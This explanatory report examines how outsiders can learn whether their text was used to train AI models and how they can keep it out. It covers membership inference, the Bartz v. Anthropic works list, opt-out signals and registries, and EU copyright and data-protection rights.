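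For anyone making an accusation, the false-positive rate matters more than average accuracy. On the smaller Llama model, the attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* identified 12.4% of the training texts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of other texts. Suppose 1,000 novelists test their books, the same rates apply, and the developer used 100 of the books. The attack would correctly flag about 12 books and wrongly flag 9. It would miss the other 88 that were used, so a novelist whose book was not flagged would learn almost nothing. A publisher with thousands of articles has better prospects because it can combine many weak signals, but it also needs similar articles that the developer certainly did not use.

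Word-for-word reproduction of a long passage is much stronger evidence that a model was trained on it, but this seldom happens with ordinary web pages. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 documents that their attack had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Being in the corpus and influencing an answer

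Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the town's pool opened in 1936, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the residents' article. The article was in the corpus, but it may not have influenced the answer. The council's website and the local newspaper may give the same date, in which case the chatbot would have given the same answer without the article. OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading its matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true.

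To establish that a text influenced a model's answer, a researcher would have to show that the answer would have been different if the developer had left the text out of the training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without the text, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from the model's gradients, which determine how each training example adjusts the parameters. According to the OLMoTrace paper, these also require too much computation for corpora of trillions of tokens.

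Other researchers look for the document that best supports an answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests this with 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, so the source of each fact is known. It also includes decoy articles on the same topics without the crucial facts, to catch methods that only find similar wording. The paper's best method, which learns to match a model's responses to documents, placed the right source in its top ten about 52% of the time, compared with 35% for the best ordinary search method. These figures are averages over nine models and five ways of asking, four of them modelled on attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

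Someone still has to supply the documents to rank, so this method does not reveal what a closed corpus contains. A web corpus also has millions of times as many candidates, and many pages may support the same fact. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that researchers can trace knowledge from training data into a model's parameters only if the developer discloses both.

The proof an outsider needs depends on the complaint. A novelist who objects to a developer copying their book needs to show only that the developer copied it. Someone who blames a web page for a chatbot's false statement, or wants a share of the money an answer earns, has to show that the text influenced the chatbot's output, and current methods cannot do that reliably for large models.

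### The list of books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A lawsuit produced the most useful record of what one closed developer collected. In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books. Their complaint was about Books3, a known dataset of pirated books. They learned only after the case gave their lawyers access to internal records that Anthropic had also downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025) notes that the company had not disclosed this publicly.

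The judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but let the claims about the pirated copies continue. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

To work out whom the settlement should pay, the writers' lawyers searched about 7 million files that Anthropic had given them, according to *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, a page on the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. They looked in the files and their metadata for an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon give to books. They then matched these numbers to registrations at the US Copyright Office and added names from publishing databases. Anyone can search the resulting list of 482,460 works by title, author, publisher or number.

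That is about 7% of the number of files. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that many files were duplicates or foreign editions, and that many other books lacked an identifying number or timely registration. The writers' lawyers defended these limits in a draft order for the judge, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), arguing that matching books to registrations by title or author alone would be costly and prone to error.

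Authors who found their book on the list could claim about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, but they usually had to share the money with their publisher. They could also object, or opt out and keep the right to sue. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, and valid opt-outs for 1,802. SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, encouraged claimants in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* to correct errors, because the pirate libraries' metadata was unreliable.

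This took a lot of work. The lawyers obtained more than 2 million pages of documents, took part in 20 depositions (formal interviews under oath) and argued 17 motions about access to evidence. In the last weeks, their experts inspected Anthropic's data and source code almost daily in a secure environment. The court put the cost of administering the settlement at about $15 million, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports $101.5 million in lawyers' fees. Together, these come to about $240 per listed work, though the money also paid for the rest of the lawsuit, notifying authors and handling payments.

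A listing proves that Anthropic downloaded a book, but not that any version of its chatbot, Claude, trained on it. Lieff Cabraser, one of the writers' law firms, says in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified that it had used nothing from the two libraries in its commercial models, but an outsider cannot check this from the list.

Authors whose books are not on the list learn even less. A book may be missing because Anthropic never downloaded it or because the author registered it too late. The court refused requests to add works, although these authors keep their right to sue. Some found their books in a LibGen search tool published by *The Atlantic*, but the magazine compiled its data in 2025, and Anthropic's downloads date from 2021 and 2022. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) adds that only LibGen, of the two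 collections, appears to be publicly available. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy its pirated files once its legal duties to preserve evidence end, after which it may be impossible to check an unlisted book.

### Why exclusion is harder to trace

All these methods look for signs that a text was used, and a text that was left out leaves none. Two training runs could differ only in why the pool article is missing. The crawler never visited the page in one run, and a quality classifier rejected it in the other. The two corpora would be identical, and so would the models, so no test of the models would show the group which had happened.

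Membership inference cannot establish that the article is missing, because it fails to detect most texts that are present. A search of an open corpus or an honest portrait can establish that it is missing, but not why. The group could investigate further by itself, as the table shows, but if the developer is closed, the group would soon run out of things to check.

| Possible reason | What the group can check | What the developer's records would add |
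|---|---|---|
| Never crawled | Its own server logs and Common Crawl's archives | Which crawls the developer used |
| Blocked domain | Public blocklists | Which list the developer used, and when |
| Failed a language or format rule | The result of running public filters on the page | The actual rules and thresholds |
| Low quality score | Scores from open classifiers | The score from the developer's own classifier |
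| Removed as a duplicate | Whether other sites carry the same text | Which copy the developer kept |

If the corpus is open and its code is published, the group could rerun the whole pipeline on its page and might find the answer. If the corpus is closed, the group could at most form a plausible theory. If the page is in Common Crawl and fails a widely used rule about bullet points, that rule could well have removed it, but the developer may have dropped the rule, as Meituan did with five of the traditional rules. The public summaries that the EU requires would not help, because they leave out quality filtering.

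A log of every document would show whether the text was used. A developer unwilling to open its log could instead publish a data portrait for each stage of its pipeline. If the article matched the portrait made before the format rules but not the one made after them, the group would know that those rules had removed it. The early portraits would be large. If a portrait takes up 3% as much space as the text it covers, one for the 330 terabytes that reached Reflection's fuzzy deduplication would take about 10 terabytes, slightly more than the basic log of 88-byte records. Portraits also track words rather than pages, so if the newspaper's reprint survived every stage, the group's own copy of the article would appear to have survived too.

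## How can people keep their text out, and do the signals work?

A novelist who doesn't want to sue over a book that a developer has already copied can try to keep her next one out of training corpora. By default, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns in text or data. Rightsholders can withdraw this permission by expressly reserving the use in an appropriate manner. On the public web, they can do so with an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that developers should not train AI on the content.

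Once a rightsholder has reserved their rights, a developer needs permission to mine their text, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer's copyright policy to respect these reservations, or opt-outs. However, Article 3 of the EU copyright directive lets research organisations mine text for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects.

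The EU's highest court has not yet interpreted the rule. In the court's first case on generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the court that the questions about training are hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional.

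The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION in Germany for including his picture in a dataset even though the picture agency's terms of use prohibited automated copying. The appeal court in Hamburg held that an opt-out is machine-readable only if a program can act on it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. The court applied this test using the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, and Kneschke lost. A sentence at the foot of the novelist's website may therefore not be enough, though the argument for it gets stronger as programs get better at reading.

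### Place, file or content

Suppose the novelist posts her first chapter on her own website. The oldest signal she can use is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site that lists crawlers and the pages they should not visit. Two lines can exclude one crawler from the whole site. But she has to know the crawler's name and add an entry whenever a new crawler appears. If she excludes all crawlers, her site also disappears from search engines.

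French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which applies to a purpose, text and data mining, rather than to particular crawlers. A site sets a flag to 1 to reserve the right to mine its content, and can add a second file with terms, such as payment.

Both signals apply to a web address. If a fan pastes the chapter into a forum, the forum's settings apply to that copy and may allow every crawler. A developer could then take the chapter from the forum without ignoring any signal it had seen.

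Other signals are attached to individual files. The picture industry's IPTC standard has a field for data-mining permissions, and C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, can carry similar statements. These signals stay with a photograph when someone copies the whole file, but many platforms remove them to save space. They are even less useful for the chapter, because text copied and pasted from a file doesn't carry them.

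A fingerprint is computed from the words of a text, so nothing has to be attached to the text. The novelist records the fingerprint and her opt-out in a registry. A developer that finds the chapter on the forum can compute the fingerprint again and look it up.

| Signal | Attached to | What happens when the fan copies the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, TDMRep | Web address | The forum's settings replace the novelist's |
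| IPTC, C2PA | File | The pasted text has no metadata |
| Registered fingerprint | Content | It should match, unless the fan changed or added too much |

### Who blocks crawlers, and which crawlers obey

Websites began to restrict AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the change in *Consent in Crisis*, a Data Provenance Initiative audit of 14,000 web domains that supply C4 and two other corpora. Within a year, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of use restricted 45% of C4's tokens, but because those terms are written in ordinary language, a crawler might be free to ignore them under the Hamburg court's test.

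Blocking has since spread unevenly. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did. If developers obey these signals and do nothing else, their corpora will lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

Many individual authors cannot use the signals. A survey of 203 professional artists in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that many did not know about robots.txt or could not edit the file because a hosting company controlled it. The novelist may have the same problem if she uses a website builder.

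Not all crawlers obey robots.txt, either. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* by changing the rules on their university's websites and observing 130 bots that identified themselves. Over 40 days, the bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covers one institution and provides less evidence about bots that hide their identity, which are probably no more likely to comply.

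TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers are not a random sample of websites. An IETF report on a workshop about AI crawlers also describes considerable differences in how they treat the file. In October 2026, Creative Commons complained to the European Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) of "no respect for existing tools". That is too sweeping, since most of the visits TollBit counted did not ignore robots.txt, but site owners cannot rely on the file to keep out every AI crawler.

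Some sites therefore block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries much of the web's traffic, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Blocking works better than asking a crawler to stay away, as long as Cloudflare recognises the crawler, but it does not affect the forum copy.

### Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

A new robots.txt file also has no effect on a page that Common Crawl saved in 2016. The makers of Apertus, the Swiss models whose public summary received the best grades, dealt with this by checking the robots.txt files that websites had in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from crawls going back to 2013. According to their 2025 technical report, they lost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

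In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without data from opted-out sites. Leaving out those sites had almost no effect on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Several of the researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had an interest in showing that models can respect opt-outs and still perform well. The study used small models and opt-outs as they stood in January 2025, and performance could fall further if more specialist publishers opt out.

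Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs made after a crawl but before training. But a site that closed in 2019 cannot publish a new robots.txt file, so its pages stay in the corpus. Whoever controls a domain now also decides for its old pages, and may not have written them. The novelist's chapter stays in too if the forum allows crawlers.

Few developers have promised to go this far. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, commits its signatories to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. The code, as reproduced in Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), leaves other data crawled by third parties to ordinary copyright law. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive is therefore in a less certain position than one that runs its own crawler,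 even if both obtain the same page.

### The search for a common vocabulary

robots.txt can tell a crawler to stay away, but it has no standard way to say "index this page for search, but don't train on it". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to fix this. The group was to define a vocabulary of uses that people could allow or refuse, and ways to attach these preferences to web content.

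*Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) describes how the group got stuck. Keller works for the think tank Open Future, wrote the proposal on which the group based its first draft, and is an editor of the current one. Publishers wanted to refuse more than training. A chatbot that fetches and summarises an article can take away the article's readers even if nobody trained a model on it. AI developers opposed a category for this use. Some public-interest groups also had doubts, because it might give website owners more control over public information than copyright does.

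Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses. Companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that search now depends so heavily on AI that they could not separate the two. According to Keller, at the end of 2025 the dominant search provider still offered no way to refuse AI summaries without leaving its search index. A publisher that depends on search traffic could hardly opt out of the summaries under that arrangement.

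Participants also disagreed about a category covering all text and data mining. Supporters pointed out that generative AI had arrived before anyone could refuse it specifically, and they wanted a way to refuse other unforeseen uses. Opponents feared that such a broad refusal would block legitimate uses.

In September 2025, the chairs issued a last call, the usual final check for objections. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants objected to the whole approach. They argued that AI is a technique, so refusing it is like refusing to let someone process a page with a particular programming language, and that people should instead state preferences about what their text is used for. A redesign along these lines also failed to win agreement, and by November the group was "back to square one", according to IETF AIPREF Working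 Group's *Session Summary* (2025). The group moved its deadline to August 2026 and cut most of the disputed terms.

The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories of use, though according to a notice at the top, the group has not reached consensus on any of the draft. A site owner can write *train-ai=n* to refuse training and *search=y* to allow search. If two statements about the same text conflict, the refusal applies. Without a statement, the preference is unknown, and the draft leaves the default to the developer or the law.

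The draft defines "train-ai" to cover changes to the parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. A quality classifier only scores text, so a developer could apparently use the novelist's chapter as an example of good writing for its classifier without going against her preference. The search category also allows training models that serve only the search application. Keller and Thomson state that the draft does not ensure that anyone follows a preference.

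Companies have meanwhile introduced their own vocabularies. In September 2025 Cloudflare launched Content Signals, which adds three terms to robots.txt, covering search, AI training and the use of content as input to an AI system. The Really Simple Licensing standard, backed mostly by American publishers, adopted these terms and added others, as well as a way to demand payment. Keller worries that Cloudflare could set the standard in practice because it can also enforce its signals. He also points out that paid access favours organisations that can manage licences and payments, which the novelist would struggle to do.

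### The Commission's list of protocols

The Code of Practice also commits signatories to obey other opt-out protocols if standards bodies have adopted them, or if they are widely used and generally agreed on through an EU process. The European Commission started that process in December 2025 with a survey about seven protocols. The table shows their status in early 2026, according to Keller and to Open Future's survey response.

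| Protocol | Condition in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| TDMRep | Working, but with limited use, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA assertions | Mature, but easily stripped from files |
| ai.txt | Discontinued |
| Spawning's Do Not Train registry | Discontinued |
| TDM·AI | Based on fingerprints, not yet in active use |
| JPEG Trust | Does not work as an opt-out |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Does not work as an opt-out |

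That leaves two working candidates, though their supporters would dispute some of this. In a 2025 presentation at W3C, a web standards consortium, TDMRep's promoters said that major book publishers, academic publishers and newspapers had adopted it, inside and outside the EU. This could be true even if only a tiny fraction of the web's sites use TDMRep, since a few large publishers can own a lot of text.

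The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* gives the fullest account of the technology industry's position. It comes from a site run by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. It rejects all seven protocols, supports robots.txt and the IETF's work, and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshop. It also warns that signals can contradict each other. A site might reserve all mining rights through TDMRep while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler, leaving the developer unsure which to follow.

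The industry is right that file metadata often disappears, which Open Future also acknowledges. The industry's claim that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt is weaker, because TDMRep can express a refusal that applies to every developer without naming each crawler. If two signals contradict each other, the Commission could adopt the IETF draft's rule that a refusal wins, so possible contradictions are not a good reason to reject a second signal. Relying on the IETF would also benefit the industry while the IETF cannot agree.

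CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which photographers have used for more than 20 years, alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA. Photographers often don't control the websites where their pictures appear, so robots.txt is of little use to them. IPTC, which maintains the metadata standard, also took part in the consultation and would benefit if the Commission recognised it.

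Both sides say they want a standard way to opt out. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out system against proposals to require permission first, but accepts that it needs a standard machine-readable format. Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing work, also wants a standard, and an EU registry.

### How a fingerprint registry would work

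The Commission's feasibility study for such a registry, published in July 2026, proposes fingerprints based on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* sets out the steps. The article is enthusiastic and carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Commission's.

The novelist would run free software on her chapter to compute its ISCC. She could do this in her web browser without uploading the text. She would then create a record in the registry and mark it as opted out. She could change her mind later by updating the record. Large publishers could register thousands of works at once through an automated connection.

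A developer would obtain a page, compute its ISCC fingerprint and check it against the registry, then drop the page if it matched an opt-out. Because the developer must already have the text to compute the fingerprint, the study adds a separate list of excluded websites that crawlers could check before visiting.

An ISCC has several parts. One is an ordinary hash of the file, which matches only exact copies. Another, the content code, is designed so that similar texts get similar codes. The software breaks the chapter's text into short overlapping strings of characters and derives the code, usually 64 bits long, from hashes of those strings. If the fan corrects two spelling mistakes, most of the strings stay the same, and so do most of the bits.

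The developer has to decide how many bits can differ before two codes no longer count as a match. If a developer checked Reflection's 97 billion documents against a registry of 6.5 million texts, even one accidental exact match would be unlikely, assuming the codes of unrelated texts behave like random numbers. Allowing three bits to differ would produce about 1,500 accidental matches, a trivial number, but allowing eight would produce about 175 million. A developer that wants to catch heavily edited copies will therefore need longer codes or a second comparison, either of which could remove most of the accidental matches.

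Even a generous limit misses some copies. If the fan posts two paragraphs of the chapter in a long discussion, the page's code depends mostly on the discussion. A translation shares almost none of the original strings.

Fingerprints can also match copies that the person opting out doesn't control. If the local newspaper reprints the residents' pool article and registers an opt-out for it, the fingerprint will match the residents' own page too. A robots.txt opt-out would have covered only the newspaper's site. Someone would have to decide whose preference counts, and Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the registry would not rule on ownership. The study it reports on describes procedures for redress and disputes, but the residents would first have to discover that their page had been left out.

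### Costs, the pilot and compliance

CommonsDB, an 18-month pilot registry with European Commission funding, collected more than 6.5 million ISCC declarations about public domain or openly licensed works. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, reports that a complete copy of the registry runs on a Mac mini, so a developer could check pages against a local copy without delay. Each declaration's digital signature proves who made it, but not that it is true.

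Lookups should therefore be a small part of the cost. Most of it will probably come from checking identities, helping small rightsholders register and handling disputes. CommonsDB had only five suppliers, all cultural or Wikimedia organisations, so it barely tested this work. The feasibility study includes indicative cost scenarios, but STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* calls the registry expensive to build and maintain. STM represents academic publishers, many of which can already manage their rights through their own platforms.

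The Commission plans a pilot with the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO. The office would run a central lookup service, while organisations such as collecting societies and national bodies would register the works. Keller and Posth (2026) argue in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* for many certified registries under EUIPO's supervision, because the organisations that know the works can best correct mistakes. Posth founded Liccium, which develops TDM·AI, so his company could gain from such a system.

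STM's other objection is harder to answer. A registry makes opt-outs easier to find, but it does not make anyone comply with them. The check happens inside the developer's pipeline, where the novelist cannot see it, so a developer that never opened the registry can give her the same assurance as an honest one. A per-document log like the one described earlier could help if it recorded which version of the registry the developer used and if its code for the deciding rule showed that a page had matched an opt-out.

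The registry also puts the work on authors. The British government considered a similar opt-out system and shelved it after respondents objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out of every copy on every platform. Fingerprints would reduce that burden, since one entry covers many copies, but the novelist would still have to know about the registry and use it before training begins. Opting out does not remove text from a finished model, so she would need other legal rights to have it removed.

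### Two schemes that people have used

Spawning, a start-up founded by artists, opened a search tool in 2022 that let people find their images in LAION's datasets and register an opt-out. Stability AI agreed to respect the registry when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, an image model. By March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out images. Platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation had submitted nearly all of them on behalf of artists, and people using the search tool had submitted only about 40,000.

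It also depended on Spawning, which appears to have stopped operating in the summer of 2025, according to Keller. Its registry and ai.txt were discontinued. An opt-out that ends when a start-up closes protects people poorly, which is a fair argument for having a public office run the central service.

BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, lets programmers remove their work from its dataset, The Stack, which consists of computer code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Programmers can enter their GitHub username on a search page called "Am I in The Stack?" to see which of their projects are included and ask for their removal. Before training its StarCoder2 model, BigCode announced a deadline of 20 November 2023 for requests. It then removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, a total of 22,066 files from a source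 collection of more than 3 billion.

Fewer than one file in 100,000 left the corpus. Perhaps programmers who had already chosen permissive licences were content, or most of them never heard about the deadline. But the scheme let people look up their own work and get it removed before training, which no public summary under the AI Act allows. This was possible because every GitHub project has a named account, which most web pages lack. Even so, copies of someone's code in other people's accounts could remain.

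All these schemes are built for people who want their text left out. The residents' group could state *train-ai=y* on its site, or put the pool article under an open licence and register it, as CommonsDB's suppliers do. A developer would know that it may use the article, but its quality classifier could still reject it. The group may also have opted out by accident. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites that use its network. If the group's site is one of these and nobody changed the setting, the crawlers may never have reached the page.

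## What legal rights exist to challenge a decision, and what can they change after training?

People who missed the chance to opt out, or whose opt-out a developer ignored, need a legal right to make the developer act. In the EU, they have four main routes.

| Route | Who can use it | What the complaint is about | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection law | A person whom the text identifies | Use of their personal data | The developer, then a national authority or a court |
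| Copyright law | The author or publisher | Copying without permission | A court |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Rightsholders and their representatives | A breach of the code's copyright commitments | The developer, if it signed |
| AI Act | Anyone | A breach of the Act, for example in a high-risk system | A national authority |

All four exist to stop a developer from doing something or to make it meet a general standard, which suits the novelist better than the residents' group.

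### Personal data in scraped text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives rights to people whom a text identifies, whether or not they wrote it. The woman who wants a developer to delete a page about her illness can use these rights. The residents' group has no GDPR claim over the pool article, because an association has no data-protection rights of its own and the article is about a building.

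Article 15 lets the woman ask whether a developer holds data about her and get a copy. Article 21 lets her object to its use, and Article 17 lets her have it erased if, for example, her objection succeeds. The developer normally has a month to answer. If the developer does not comply, she can complain to the national data-protection authority or go to court.

To use the right to object, she must have "grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and the developer can keep using her data if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. A page about an illness gives her a strong case, but a general dislike of AI probably would not.

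*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) gives the fullest official account of how this applies to web text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national authorities, published it as a draft for consultation in July. The draft covers private companies that scrape the web themselves, pay someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. It does not cover organisations that only collect data for others to use, which seems to leave out Common Crawl's own role. The scraper and the developer are normally responsible for their own processing, so the woman may have to write to both.

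Much of the draft is about keeping personal data out of the corpus. Developers should set precise collection criteria, filter out unnecessary categories such as bank and location data, and avoid whole sites full of sensitive material, such as social networks used mainly by minors. They should also leave out sites that clearly refuse scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA. To keep the data accurate, they should prefer official and well-maintained sources, record when they scraped each item and check random samples. The scraping date would help the woman if the page describes an illness she recovered from ten years ago.

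These refusals also affect the developer's legal basis for using personal data. Most developers rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR. They must have a lawful and specific interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. If a platform blocks scrapers and forbids training, the EDPB says people cannot reasonably expect that developers will train on their posts there, which counts against the developer in the last test. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file does not mean anyone has consented.

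Finding the page in the training data is harder than claiming the right. If a developer has no need to know whose data it holds, it does not have to identify people just to answer their requests. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, then do not apply unless the person supplies information that identifies them in the data. So the woman should send the page's address and a passage from it as well as her name. A developer with a log of every document could look up the address at once, but one without any index might truthfully answer that it cannot find her. To that extent, developers benefit from keeping poor records. The exemption does not cover Article 21, but a developer still has to find the page before it can stop using it.

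The EDPB considers it good practice for developers to publish a searchable list of the addresses they scraped, with collection dates. The woman would learn far more from this list than from the AI Act's public summary. The EDPB also suggests an opt-out list that lets people object before collection begins. Neither measure is compulsory, but a developer that adopts them has a better chance of passing the balancing test.

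The GDPR gives health data stronger protection, prohibiting its use unless a specific exception applies, yet any developer that scrapes the web will collect some. To address this, the draft draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines in which the EU's highest court applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may be able to rely on similar reasoning if it collected the data incidentally, could not reliably have spotted it in advance, and takes steps to stop it spreading. Those steps include deleting the data when someone's request plausibly indicates that it is sensitive. The woman's request would easily meet that standard.

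### What the EDPB admits about trained models

These rights work best before training. The EDPB concedes that afterwards "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". For sensitive data, it therefore asks developers to filter the model's outputs, keep monitoring them, and test whether outsiders can extract the data. In the longer term, it says, developers should consider unlearning, a set of methods for removing what a model learned from particular text. According to the draft, technical progress might one day make guaranteed deletion possible.

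Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing on the firm's blog Privacy World, reply that the EDPB's demands are inconsistent with this admission. The balancing test lets a developer offset harm to people with measures that reduce it. But an output filter leaves the data in the model and only keeps it out of the outputs, so in their view the test rewards effort. They also reject the comparison with search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it has gone, and a trained model has no equivalent.

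They make a similar objection about data collection. The EDPB accepts that a company crawling the web may not know what it has gathered, yet asks it for precise criteria and filters as if it did. They conclude that the draft in practice requires a good record of diligence and should state this openly.

The search-engine objection seems right insofar as the judgment depended on a remedy that models lack. The objection to output filters is slightly overstated. If a chatbot stops telling strangers about the woman's illness, she has gained something, even though she has to trust the filter to keep working. A filter that runs before training also reduces the intrusion. The critics describe the exception from notifying people individually as reserved essentially for archives, research and statistics, but one of the EDPB's own examples applies it to an AI developer that gathers twenty years of forum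 posts. The mismatch is worst for people who learn about the use of their data after the model is finished, which will be most of those affected because nobody has to tell them personally.

### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi sets out the old and new wording in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026). A new Article 88c would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. In exchange, people would get an "unconditional right to object". They would not have to give reasons, and the developer could not override the objection by citing compelling grounds of its own.

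National governments at first resisted the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a compromise text of 15 April 2026 that explicitly opposed it. On 21 October, however, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

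The Council's version drops the unconditional right. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that some countries pressed for a right to object and got a reference to the existing Article 21. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), dismisses the reference as empty because Article 21 would apply anyway. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text as extending the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Both readings can be correct, depending on the developer's legal basis. Article 21 currently covers processing that relies on legitimate interest or a public task, so the Council's wording could help where a developer relies on another basis, such as a contract with its users. For scraped text, developers nearly always rely on legitimate interest, so the woman would have the same right as today.

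Noyb, a campaign group, also says the Council's text would make AI processing automatically lawful. In Cornelißen's reading, the balancing test would still apply because it is part of the legal basis the new article refers to. Even then, a developer could cite the article as a sign that lawmakers expect training to pass the test.

The Commission would also let companies refuse an access request from someone who "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. To refuse a request as excessive, a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it is. If a novelist sought evidence for a copyright claim by asking a developer what data it held about her, the developer could try to refuse the request as an abuse. The Council also wants to make refusals easier, though Cornelißen notes that its press release does not specify how far this goes.

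The Commission would require developers to delete sensitive data found in a corpus unless deletion takes disproportionate effort, in which case they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. According to Cornelißen's summary, the Council would allow this fallback only if deletion is technically impossible. The Council's version would be stricter for datasets, from which a developer can delete a page fairly easily, but it might make little difference to finished models.

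None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

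### The complaint channel for rightsholders

Signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey robots.txt. They must also name a contact and accept electronic complaints from affected rightsholders or their representatives, such as collecting societies. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires complaints to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The company must act on them "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time". It may decline a complaint that is "manifestly unfounded" or identical to one it has already answered from the same rightsholder.

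Even this duty was added late. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* notes that the third draft contained no express commitment to act on complaints.

The grounds for declining a complaint are reasonable, since a company should not have to keep answering the same one, but the company itself decides whether they apply to complaints about its own conduct. The code provides no outside reviewer, fixed deadline or particular remedy, though the novelist can still go to court. It also doesn't define when two complaints are identical. If she complains about one model and then complains again when the company releases the next, the company might treat the second complaint as a repeat.

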